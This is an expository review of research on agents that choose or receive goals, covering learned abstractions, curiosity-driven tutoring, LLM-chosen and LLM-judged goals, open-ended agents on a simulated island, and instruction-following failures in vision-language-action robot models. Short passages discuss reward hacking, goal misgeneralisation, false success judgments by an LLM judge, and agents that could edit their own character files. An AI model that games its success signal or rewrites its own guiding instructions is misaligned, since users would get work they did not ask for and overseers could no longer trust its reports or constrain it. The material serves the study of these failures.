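4. If the predictions fall partly inside the target region and partly outside, GARA divides the starting region in two and checks each part again.

For example, a room may have a doorway only in the upper part of its right-hand wall. An agent that goes right from the upper half passes through the doorway, but from the lower half it reaches the wall. GARA would split the room into an upper and a lower region without any prior information about doorways.

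Over 20 runs in a U-shaped maze, GARA's success rate came close to that of an agent with regions drawn by hand. HIRO, an agent that uses individual states as goals, didn't learn to solve the maze in the same time. This shows that an agent can find a useful abstraction for itself, at least when its state is a position and a velocity in two dimensions.

GARA's regions are still very different from a predicate like "red close to blue". In the maze, they are boxes, each covering a range of positions and sometimes one direction of movement. If two blocks can slide along a line, the pairs of positions in which they are close form a diagonal band. A few boxes can cover this band only roughly, and a closer fit takes many. The regions also depend on how well the low-level policy works, so a split may reflect a skill the agent hasn't yet learned rather than a feature of the world.

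The regions don't have names either. Someone can see on a plot that one of them is the top left corner with movement to the right, but there is no ordinary word for it. The group has since worked on this problem. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) lists several projects in which Ji, Zadem and Nguyen use large language models to connect people's instructions to a symbolic representation that changes as the agent learns.

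### Predicates from vision-language models

Pretrained models suggest a different approach, which is to take the predicates from human language in the first place. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, use a vision-language model both to propose predicates and to judge from camera images whether they are true. Their system, pix2pred, starts with a few predicates supplied by people and a set of skills such as grasping and wiping. It then learns from demonstrations:

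1. The model looks at images from each demonstration, with the name of the skill used between them, and proposes facts such as "there are no objects on the table". In most tasks this gives over 100 different predicates.
2. The model labels every proposed predicate as true or false in every image.
3. A search program adds predicates one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a score for how efficiently a planner could solve the demonstrated tasks. It stops when the improvement becomes small.
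4. The program learns rules that state which predicates each skill requires and which it changes.

For a new task, the vision-language model describes the scene with the chosen predicates, and an ordinary planner finds a sequence of skills.

Athalye and colleagues tested this with a Boston Dynamics Spot robot on two tasks, clearing a table (after 6 human demonstrations) and operating a juicer (after 10). Each task had five variations, including new objects and new goals, with three trials of each. The system produced a correct plan in all 15 table trials and 10 of the 15 juicer trials. A vision-language model that planned directly from the same demonstrations produced correct plans in 11 table trials and 5 juicer trials. The number of trials was small, and the results measure correct plans, not completed tasks.

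The search in step 3 was essential. In simulation, results were worse when the vision-language model chose the predicates instead, and the system failed completely when it kept all of them. A predicate can sound sensible and still be useless for planning, or too hard to judge reliably from an image. Every failure on the physical robot happened because the model misjudged a predicate during the test.

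People can't ask pix2pred for new kinds of outcome, because a goal for a new task has to use the predicates that people supplied at the beginning. For clearing the table, those were whether something was wiped, inside a container or in the robot's grip, and whether the gripper was empty. The invented predicates, such as whether an object is an eraser, help the planner reach the goal. *ExoPredicator* (2025) has a similar division, since the model receives the goal predicate in its prompt and has to invent a few others. Neither system lets a person use an invented predicate in a later request, though nothing obvious prevents it.

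*PDDL-ART* (2026) has a vision-language model write the goal as well, from a demonstration and a description of the task in words. One of its test tasks is an oil change, in which the cap is fastened to the engine both before and after the work. With only the predicate "fastened", the goal is already true at the start and the robot has nothing to do. The model therefore has to invent a predicate such as "the cap has been opened once". As with the doors that swing shut, the solution is to add a memory to the state, but here the model itself has to detect that one is missing.

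### Requests that a fixed vocabulary rules out

Two layouts with the same nine bits are the same goal to DECSTR, however different they look to a person. Many simple requests therefore have no equivalent in its goal space:

| Request | What the nine bits leave out |
|---|---|
| Put red to the left of blue | Direction |
| Leave a 10 cm gap between red and blue | Exact distance |
| Turn the red block round | Orientation |
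| Put the blocks as far apart as possible | Degree |
| Put red on blue, then take it off again | Order of events |

Combining sentences doesn't overcome most of the limitations in the table. With "and", "or" and "not", a person can in principle pick out any of the 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) sets of possible configurations. None of these sets separates left from right, because a layout and its mirror image have the same bits. More training can't teach the distinction either, because the goal doesn't include it. A person can get round the last limitation in the table by giving two instructions in turn.

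DECSTR's policy receives the exact positions of the blocks, so the agent could probably learn to put the red block to the left of the blue one if it could represent that goal. In a simulator, adding "left of" would take one more short test and six more bits. The agent could use the test to relabel its stored attempts, but it would still have to retrain its policy and learn the new sentences. On a physical robot, someone would also have to provide a reliable detector, and a vision-language model could now serve as one for some predicates.

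Recognising that a predicate is missing may be harder than adding one. DECSTR's generator turns every sentence into nine bits, so it has no output for a request that its predicates can't express. If the instruction were to put the red block to the left of the blue one, the generator could at best choose a configuration with the two blocks close together, and the agent would count the goal as reached even if the red block ended up on the right.

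## Who chooses the goals: the agent, a teacher or a language model?

An agent that could represent every possible request would still have to decide what to practise and when to follow instructions. According to Sigaud and colleagues, an agent that decided everything for itself, without regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous, while one that needed instructions at every step would hardly seem intelligent and its teacher would have to watch it constantly.

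One proposal is that agents should set their own goals while people influence the choice. In IMAGINE, the agent builds its goals from words it has heard, so its partner influences which goals it can represent. In *Help Me Explore*, the method that Akakzia and colleagues designed for GANGSTR, a tutor instead suggests which goal to try next.

### One goal at the edge and one just beyond

Without a tutor, GANGSTR chooses its goals only from arrangements of the five blocks that it has already produced. The blocks are never stacked at the start of an episode, and random movement almost never builds a tower of four, so the agent doesn't get to practise building one.

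The tutor is a program with a complete version of the graph of arrangements that GANGSTR builds as it practises. It also has a list of the arrangements GANGSTR has produced so far. Tutoring works like this:

1. The tutor picks a familiar arrangement that is one move away from an unfamiliar one, such as a tower of three with two loose blocks.
2. The agent tries to build it.
3. If it succeeds, the tutor immediately proposes the unfamiliar arrangement, here the same tower with a fourth block on top.
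4. If the agent fails at this second goal, it stores the pair.
5. In episodes without the tutor, the agent practises a stored pair half of the time. Otherwise it picks at random from the arrangements it has produced.

The tutor never moves a block or demonstrates anything. Akakzia and colleagues base the method on Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, which is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

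Choosing goals by learning progress doesn't provide the same help, because the goals at which an agent is improving may not lead to anything new. Akakzia and colleagues tested this with a version of GANGSTR that had no tutor and chose goals by learning progress. They gave it extra information by sorting its goals into the 11 types of construction used in the tests. It did better than an agent that chose goals at random, but didn't master every type. Another version chose the goals whose value it was least sure of, and did no better than the random agent. An agent with a tutor in one episode out of 500 outperformed both versions.

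### How much tutoring is enough?

Akakzia and colleagues varied the share of tutored episodes from 0 to 100%, with five runs at each setting.

| Share of tutored episodes | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never found towers of four or five |
| 0.1% | Clearly better than no tutoring, and began to master harder constructions |
| 0.2% | Found and mastered all 11 types of construction |
| 5% or 20% | Learned faster than with tutoring in every episode |
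| 100% | Over 30 percentage points better than no tutoring, but slower than 5% or 20% |

Sigaud and colleagues summarise these results as showing that a moderate rate of tutoring works best. Agents do learn fastest at that rate, but the most striking difference is between no tutoring and almost none. Once an agent has built a tower of four blocks, it can choose that tower as a goal and practise alone, so even a few suggestions have a large effect.

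The tutor also helped with constructions the agent could find by itself. Without a tutor, GANGSTR sometimes produced two separate stacks of two blocks but never learned to build them reliably. Its success rate rose only when the tutor began suggesting this goal, each time starting from an easier arrangement.

Practising failed suggestions mattered most when tutoring was rare. Without this practice, an agent with 0.2% tutoring struggled, while one with 20% reached top performance, but more slowly. With 20% tutoring and practice, the tutor ran out of new arrangements to suggest after about 30% of training, and the agent continued alone. An agent with a tutor in every episode never practised the suggestions it had failed, which may be why it learned more slowly.

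Unlike the simulated tutor, a human teacher would rarely have a map of everything a learner could do or a complete list of what it has done. The tutor also has no goal of its own beyond getting the agent to discover every arrangement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a little well-informed advice helps an agent explore, but it doesn't test whether advice makes the agent more useful to a particular person.

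### Guided play in children

Sigaud and colleagues see a parallel with *guided play*, in which an adult steers a child's discoveries without taking over. Education researchers contrast it with free play, where the child explores alone, and direct instruction, where the adult sets each goal. Sigaud and colleagues report, without giving figures, that researchers in the field believe guided play is the most efficient of the three.

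Sigaud and colleagues draw many details from a 1976 study by Wood, Bruner and Ross, in which a tutor helped 30 children to build a pyramid from blocks. The children first played with the blocks as they liked. The tutor then interested them in the pyramid, kept them working on it and tried to stop them giving up in frustration. The children imitated only actions they could already perform fairly well. Sigaud and colleagues also report another study, which found that children who play with a toy before an adult shows them what to do develop their own interests, which the adult can then build on.

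Help Me Explore has some of the same features. The agent explores before the tutor intervenes, and the tutor suggests goals just beyond its current ability and leaves it to work out the movements. But the children had other things they wanted to do, so much of their tutor's work was keeping them interested, whereas GANGSTR always tries what its tutor suggests. The similarity is a reasonable source of ideas for designing agents, but the best rate of intervention for a simulated arm is not evidence of how often an adult should intervene in a child's play.

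### Weighing a suggestion against the agent's own goals

GANGSTR has no way to compare a tutor's goal with its own. The experimenters fix the share of tutored episodes, and in the others the agent picks goals at random, regardless of their value. Sigaud and colleagues argue that a more realistic agent would need to arbitrate between the two sources of goals. Different settings for this arbitration would give agents something like personalities, with some more teachable than others. The agent would also need to communicate with its tutor, for example to explain what it is trying to do.

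A less teachable agent could sometimes learn faster. Suppose an agent has almost learned to build a tower of five blocks when a tutor suggests a pyramid it can already build. If the suggestion is only for practice, the agent would do better to keep working on the tower. But if the tutor needs a pyramid, the agent fails at its task by continuing with the tower, even if it learns more that way.

Help Me Explore doesn't distinguish between advice about practice and a request for a result. A designer could let advice compete with the agent's own goals and make requests override them. The agent would then have to recognise which it had received, which is often unclear in ordinary speech, as in "Try building a pyramid". Treating unclear cases as requests would be safer, but an agent that treated everything as a request would simply do what it was told.

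### A language model as tutor and judge

Help Me Explore depends on a program that can list every arrangement of five blocks. Nobody can list everything worth doing in a kitchen, so in LMA3 Colas and colleagues used ChatGPT as a rough model of human interests and common sense. Their text-based kitchen contains seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. There are 143 possible actions, about 30 to 50 of which are available at any moment, and an episode lasts 25 steps. The system works as follows:

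1. In the first episode, the agent acts at random.
2. ChatGPT describes the goals that the agent achieved and, in a separate request, checks whether each description is true.
3. For each goal that passes, the program stores the shortest sequence of actions known to achieve it.
4. For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent picks its next goal at random from those it has stored.
5. After that, ChatGPT sees the previous episode and up to 60 stored goals, and combines two to four of these into a harder one. To serve a potato and an apple on a dining chair, for example, the agent has to fry the potato, roast the apple and put both on the chair.
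6. The agent plays back the stored sequences in order, sometimes cutting the last one short. It then acts at random, favouring actions that it has rarely tried.

The agent plays back old action sequences instead of training a neural network to choose actions. This works because the kitchen starts in the same state every time and responds to each action the same way. Colas and colleagues chose this simple method to reduce the number of requests to ChatGPT. A run of 10,000 episodes still cost about $240 at 2023 prices.

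In those 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions. This number overstates the variety, because "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" count as two goals. To check whether the goals included things people would want, the researchers wrote 69 of their own, such as slicing a potato or opening the fridge, and didn't give them to LMA3. After training, a hand-written program searched the stored sequences and found ones that achieved 98% of these goals on average. An agent trained directly on the 69 goals reached 100%.

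The search was needed because LMA3 had sometimes achieved a goal in an episode where ChatGPT described something else. So the 98% measures what the agent had done at some point in training. The agent could achieve somewhat fewer goals on request, because it couldn't look up a sequence that ChatGPT hadn't labelled with the requested goal.

ChatGPT was more useful for describing outcomes than for proposing goals. Its proposals increased the variety of goals only slightly, and nearly all of them were recipes. Changing the 11 examples in the prompt for descriptions had a larger and more lasting effect. When people replaced simple examples with ones such as using the oven for a second time, the agent collected more varied goals and more that combined several actions. This lets a person influence thousands of goals with little effort. Colas and colleagues used it to increase variety, but didn't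 test whether it could direct the agent towards one user's needs.

The researchers labelled 100 attempts by hand to measure how reliably ChatGPT judged success. ChatGPT rejected about 9% of the 56 real successes and accepted about 9% of the 44 failures. If the errors were independent, an agent that failed at a goal ten times would have a 61% chance of having at least one of those failures accepted as a success.

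The rule for storing sequences can make a false success permanent. A short sequence that ChatGPT wrongly accepts replaces a longer one that works, and a longer correct sequence can't displace it later. ChatGPT also scored LMA3 on the goals it had invented, so those scores contain the same kind of error. The 9% figure is for a 2023 model, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes, but any judge with false positives could cause this problem.

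### Do language models choose goals as people do?

LMA3 relies on ChatGPT to reflect what people find worth doing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares the goals that people and language models choose for themselves. The human data came from 175 people who had played a potion-brewing game. On each turn, a player chose one of six potions and then guessed which two or four ingredients to add and in what order. The game reported only whether the recipe was right.

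After a short practice, players could choose any potion on each of 144 turns. They then took a surprise test on all six. They earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn several of them came largely from their own interest.

Molinaro and colleagues gave a text version to five models, with 50 runs each. One of these, Centaur, is a model that its developers trained on psychology experiments so that it would behave like a human participant. The averages, in per cent, were as follows:

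| Player | Correct recipes during free choice | Correct recipes in the test | Turns repeating the previous potion | Turns on two-ingredient potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 64 | 54 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 99 | 53 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 22 | 93 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 16 | 93 | 62 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68 | 19 | 94 | 88 |
| Centaur | 26 | 17 | 35 | 63 |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and repeated it. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player who knew one potion out of six would get. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but seldom found the recipe. In each of its 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list most often. People tended to work through the potions, learn several recipes and then rehearse them in turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to this, though performance varied less across its runs than across people.

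Most attempts to make the models more human-like had little effect. When Molinaro and colleagues asked GPT-5 to reason step by step, it got 99% of its recipes right during free choice but only 32% in the test, because it still repeated the previous potion 98% of the time. Telling it to act like a student in the experiment also changed little. The overall conclusions held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, although Claude tested more combinations of acrobatic moves and got 45% right. They also held when GPT-5.4 played the on-screen version that people had used.

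Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition of a known recipe as a sign of "reward hacking", or exploiting a signal of success instead of doing what it was meant to encourage. That seems too strong here, because nobody told the players to learn all six recipes, so making the same potion again was a legitimate choice. The results are better evidence of a difference in preferences than of a failure. Molinaro and colleagues also say that matching people isn't always desirable.

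The difference matters for an agent that relies on a model to choose what it practises. A tutor that chose goals as GPT-5 did would keep suggesting something the learner had already mastered. But the models in this experiment chose goals for themselves and weren't told to seek variety, while LMA3 explicitly prompts its model for a new and harder goal. The findings therefore don't show that LMA3's prompts would fail with these models, but they are a reason not to assume that a model will choose as people would without being asked to. The goal space was also very small, with only six potions, and the main experiment ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort.

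### Agents with no assigned task

In a larger environment, an agent has to invent its goals as well as choose among them. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used Qwen3-4B, a small language model that could write code and read and save files, to do this. Before each run, the model had to write itself a task. A user could also supply a task, which the model could modify or replace. At the end of the run, the model saved notes for the next one.

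The agent solved its own tasks well but chose unimaginative ones. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to recognise perfect squares. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to how common such exercises are in its training data. The agent also repeated tasks because it did not record that it had done them. Asking it to record each task, its actions and the outcome gave the most varied results.

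When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted the next one sensibly, but the effect soon disappeared because the agent didn't save the advice. A better way to weigh a user's wishes wouldn't fix this, since the agent would still need to remember them. Nachkov and colleagues tested only one small model and report observations without success rates or comparisons, so their findings are more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

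In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested a much more capable model for longer, placing 13 separate agents, each running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost its conversation history but kept its own note files. The agent had no assigned task, and an automatic message told it to continue whenever it stopped.

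The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out patterns and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also developed different habits. One spent most of its time making pictures on the ground, with a new subject every hour, and never climbed onto a raised platform. Agents often set themselves unnecessary restrictions, such as crossing a ring of cubes without touching the ground.

Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents that had no notes.

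| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

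The underlying model didn't change during the 30 hours, so any improvement had to come from the notes. The researchers confirmed this by deleting parts of them. Throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes, and when they removed one agent's notes about this, it went from six towers to two on average. Six agents had discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known. Without its notes on this, one agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point.

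The notes could also be wrong. One agent had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. The agent that never climbed had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and that it shouldn't waste time on it. LMA3 can also preserve a false success, but a person can read and correct a written note much more easily.

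This is good evidence that an agent can learn useful things without an assigned task. It's weaker evidence for the value of choosing one's own goals, because the comparison agents had no experience at all. Another 13 agents given 30 hours with goals from a tutor or a random list might have learned as much or more. The researchers also used a language model to identify and score episodes of play, so the scores depend partly on how that model classifies play.

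The agents also had some direction from a file in their workspace, which described them as curious and easily bored. Five runs without this file and with a shorter prompt produced a similar range of activities, so the description doesn't seem to explain the variety. The choice of model mattered more. Five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of activities, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files.

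The setting probably matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck to the first potion on the list in Molinaro and colleagues' game, but it showed some playful behaviour on the island, though less than Opus 4.7. A model's choices in one environment may therefore be a poor guide to its choices in another.

### Keeping self-set goals within a user's purposes

Cloos and colleagues recognise that an agent that sets its own goals may become worse at following instructions. They suggest letting agents play in places built for play, such as a simulated island where everything is recorded, and requiring strict obedience elsewhere, such as in a factory, where a robot shouldn't improvise. The setting then determines whose goals the agent follows, which avoids much of the arbitration problem.

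A period of play doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything its user needs. Thirty hours spent on ground patterns may be harmless, but they are little help to somebody who wants a robot to load a dishwasher. The agent also keeps its notes after play ends, including false ones. Somebody has to decide when play ends, which is simple in a simulator but harder for a household robot that learns while it works.

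Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, address the question of relevance. They call what designers or users want from a robot its *purpose*. The robot represents its purposes as *desires*, which don't depend on a particular environment, and uses them to find specific goals in each environment. If the purpose is a tidy kitchen, the desire might be that everything is in its proper place, and the goal in one particular kitchen could be to have the mugs on the top shelf. The robot still explores and sets its own goals, but it concentrates on those that serve its desires.

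The framework distinguishes three open problems. The robot's desires may not match what people want, as when it learns to hide clutter instead of putting it away. Even with the right desire, it has to work out which states of an unfamiliar kitchen would satisfy that desire. Desires can also conflict, for instance when the robot could tidy the worktop or stay out of the way of someone cooking there. The framework helps designers identify which problem they face, but it doesn't provide a method for solving any of them.

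It is also hard to tell which goals serve a purpose before the robot has learned from them. Stacking mugs in a tower doesn't tidy a kitchen, but practising it may make a robot better at putting away plates. A strict filter would reject the tower, while a filter that accepted anything potentially useful would exclude almost nothing. A strict filter could also have rejected the mid-jump throw, which agents discovered through play and which later helped with a task they had not yet been given.

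One compromise would be to apply the purpose loosely to practice in a simulator and strictly to actions in the real kitchen. The purpose would need to persist between sessions, unlike the advice that Nachkov and colleagues' agent forgot, and the robot should be unable to rewrite it. On the island, the only safeguard was an instruction telling the agents not to edit the file that described their character. A household robot would need a stronger safeguard.

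## Does an agent told its goal in words pursue what the words name?

A robot that prioritizes its user's requests can still do the wrong thing if the words don't affect its arm's movements as the user expects. In 2026, several groups tested how vision-language-action models (VLAs) respond to instructions, mostly by changing a familiar scene or its usual request and recording where the arm went.

### How an instruction reaches the arm

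The vision-language model inside a VLA divides each camera image into patches and turns every patch into a *token*, a vector the network can process. It also turns the words of the instruction into tokens. Information then passes between tokens through *attention*. For each token, the network computes weights for the others and draws more information from those with higher weights. A part of the network called the action expert uses these tokens to produce a short series of movements. π0.5, one widely tested VLA, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into ten movements. The robot carries out the first five, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

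VLAs learn mainly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, each recording is paired with an instruction, and the model learns to reproduce the recorded movements. This process doesn't check whether the robot has done what the instruction says. In Colas and colleagues' terms, the model has a goal embedding, computed from the sentence, but no goal-achievement function. Training therefore encourages the model to use the words only to the extent that they help it predict the movements.

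### When the scene gives the task away

People usually record robot data one task at a time, in a scene they have set up for that task. A can beside an open drawer then nearly always means "put the can in the drawer". Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the consequence as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The left side measures how much information the instruction and the action share, given the image. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If every recording of a scene has the same instruction, this uncertainty is zero, and a model can imitate the data perfectly while ignoring the instruction. If a scene has two equally common instructions, the uncertainty is one bit.

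Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without instructions and compared it with the same model trained normally. They used two sets of simulated tasks, RoboCasa and LIBERO. Success rates were as follows, in per cent:

| Test | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
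| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

With 50 trials per task, the difference on RoboCasa could be due to chance. LIBERO Goal gives such a different result because its ten tasks share the same objects in the same layout, so the image doesn't show which task to do. A policy that picked a task at random would be right about 10% of the time.

Lian and colleagues conclude that standard VLAs often ignore language, but their comparison supports only the narrower claim that a model can do well on most of these tests without it. A model trained with instructions may still use them, and the 97.4% on LIBERO Goal shows that this one does when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. To find out what a trained model does with words in other scenes, researchers have to separate the words from the cues that normally accompany them.

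### A coin at the end of the level

Researchers had already studied a similar problem, *goal misgeneralisation*, in agents without instructions. It occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In a well-known example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

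Getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same rewards in training, so training did not favour the intended goal. Naming the goal in an instruction doesn't necessarily solve this, because a vision-language-action model (VLA) still has to learn how to move its arm in response to the words, and it can learn that from a coincidence in its training data.

### When "red" means "down"

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a set of simulated tests, and applies it to three VLAs. In one task, a robot preparing coffee has to pick up one of two objects. The instruction names either a position ("top" or "bottom") or a colour ("red" or "blue"). In training, "red" went with a downward movement because the red object was at the bottom. The researchers then recombined the layouts and instructions so that the red object was at the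 top. Unfamiliar movements can't explain the models' failures, because the models had already practised with both objects and both positions.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model grasped the correct object. The sums are added here to check whether the words had any effect.

| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | Sum | "Red" | "Blue" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 115 | 70 | 35 | 105 |
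| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 130 | 95 | 45 | 140 |

A policy that ignores the colour word grasps the red object equally often whether the instruction is "red" or "blue". Its success rates on the two instructions therefore can't add up to more than 100%, apart from chance variation. π0.5's rates added up to close to 100%, so the colour word had little effect on which object it grasped. The word had some effect on Being-H0.5, but that model favoured the upper object.

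GR00T-N1.6, by contrast, followed every position instruction but only 5% of colour instructions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. According to the researchers, it moved down when given the word "red", as it had in training, so the word worked as a direction instead of a colour. The ambiguity came from the training data, which fitted both meanings. It didn't come from the word, as it did with "close", because any person would agree which object is red.

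The percentages may come from few trials. The researchers don't give the number, but every figure is a multiple of five, which is consistent with 20 trials each. While training GR00T-N1.6 on these tasks, they froze the parts that process images and language, because training the whole model damaged what it had already learned. The parts that produce actions therefore had to learn the new tasks from fixed representations of words and images, which may have encouraged the shortcut.

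Changing the order of a task caused similar trouble. The models had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. They succeeded on 40 to 75% of these sequences. When told to pack fries and then a drink, they succeeded only 0 to 15% of the time and tended to start with the burger.

The researchers also trained π0.5 on a physical robot with 100 demonstrations. When the robot was told to put all the fruits in a basket but the mangosteen was missing, it packed the lemon and then grasped at the air where the mangosteen should have been. The researchers give no success rates for these trials, and 25 demonstrations of each set-up may be too few to teach anything more flexible. But the trials show that the problem also occurs outside simulators.

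### Six models and a moved object

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs on LIBERO Object, in which a simulated arm has to put a grocery item in a basket. Each item had one fixed position in its training demonstrations. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm was heading even if it then dropped the object.

The first test swapped the positions of the requested item and another item but kept the instruction the same. For example, when the instruction asked for alphabet soup, butter was where the soup had been. Five of the VLAs never closed the gripper on the moved item. In 796 of 800 trials, they closed it where the item used to be. π0.5 did better but reached the moved item in only 42 of 200 trials.

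This test can't show whether the scene or the instruction drew the arm to the old place, because the model had learned to associate both with it. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues therefore left the scene unchanged and requested a different item in it. They chose scenes in which that item was away from its own training position, so there were three separate places where the arm might go:

| Model | Trials | Place for the scene's usual task | Requested item's training position | The requested item | Elsewhere |
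|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly took a *scene shortcut*, going where the arm usually goes in that scene regardless of the instruction. This is the failure we would expect from Lian and colleagues' argument. The three π models mostly took an *instruction shortcut*, responding to the new request but going to where they had learned to find that item. In 1,000 trials, the six models closed on the requested item twice.

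The two shortcuts come from similar gaps in the data. If a scene always has the same instruction, the model doesn't need the words. If a named object is always in the same place, the model can learn to reach there when given the name, without finding the object in the image. Recording many different requests in one scene would discourage the first shortcut but leave the second available unless the objects' positions also vary.

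### Stated, encoded and pursued goals

When π0.5 reaches for the butter after a request for soup, there are at least two possible explanations. It may not know where the soup is, or it may have that information but not act on it. Three different senses of "goal" help to separate these cases:

| Goal | What it is | How to investigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The outcomes that the person would accept | Ask the person |
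| Encoded | What the agent's internal representation retains about those outcomes | Examine or alter the representation |
| Pursued | The outcome that the agent's behaviour keeps aiming at as circumstances change | Change the circumstances and watch |

DECSTR encodes goals in nine bits that leave out left and right, so it loses part of some stated goals. GR00T-N1.6's behaviour shows that its encoding distinguishes "red" from "blue", but not whether the model still represents them as colours. An encoding can work without resembling what it stands for, as the random codes for maze cells did, so researchers have to find out how the agent uses it.

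An agent that doesn't pursue its stated goal may not be pursuing another goal either. The CoinRun agent seemed to pursue one, since it adapted its jumps to each new level and still headed for the end. But an arm that goes to the same position whenever its instruction includes "soup" may be acting more from habit. In both cases, the stated goal doesn't determine where the agent goes.

### Blocking the instruction's two routes

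Zhang and colleagues first looked for signs that the models could still locate a named object. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from its name tokens to its new position rose from 0 to 30% in π0.5. Across nine moved objects, π0.5's name tokens gave the named object's image patches 6.4 times the average attention weight, compared with only 0.8 times in π0. PaliGemma, the vision-language model both are built on, also followed moved objects, so π0 seems to have lost this ability during robot training.

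Attention to the right place doesn't prove that the information affects the arm. To test that, Zhang and colleagues used *masking*, which blocks chosen connections inside the network:

1. They identified two routes from the instruction to the movements. On the *grounding route*, image tokens take in information from the words, and action tokens then read the image tokens. On the *direct route*, action tokens read the words themselves.
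2. To cut a route, they set the attention weights on its connections to zero in every layer. The camera images and the instruction stayed the same.
3. They ran the trials with moved objects again and compared where the gripper first closed.
4. They checked that the cuts worked. With the direct route cut, for instance, changing what the instruction tokens contained no longer changed the movements directly.

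The results for π0.5, out of 200 trials, were as follows:

| Route cut | Closed on the moved item | Closed at its training position | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column of results leaves out two of the five tasks. In those two, the moved item stood where another item had been in training, so the arm might have gone there only because it had learned to. The last column includes all five tasks, which is why the direct cut produced more completed tasks than reaches.

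Cutting the grounding route removed all the correct reaches, so those reaches had depended on π0.5's information about the object's location. Cutting the direct route instead more than doubled the number of correct reaches, so that route had been interfering with the correct movement. In the original scenes, where the object is at its training position, the arm still reached it in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so the conflict between them doesn't show up.

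Another experiment gave the two routes different instructions. In the orange juice task, the image tokens received the correct request while the action tokens received a request for a second item. The gripper then closed at the second item's training position in 16 of 50 trials, but never did so when the action tokens received the correct request or none. This evidence is more specific than a cut provides, because it shows that a particular instruction on the direct route can send the arm to a particular place.

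### What masking leaves open

"Overridden" describes only some of π0.5's failures. With the direct route cut, the arm reached the moved item in just 104 of 200 trials, even counting the two excluded tasks, so cutting that route was not enough in the other 96. Some objects also seem to be poorly encoded. The name "BBQ sauce" didn't draw more attention to the BBQ sauce than other names did, and no correction that Zhang and colleagues tried in this test made the arm reach it.

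The two routes are also not fully separate. When both were cut, no information from the instruction reached the movements, yet the gripper still closed at the training position in 86 trials, so the image alone can bring it there. In π0.5, the instruction tokens also attend to the image before the action tokens attend to them, so the direct route carries more than a memory of where each named object used to be.

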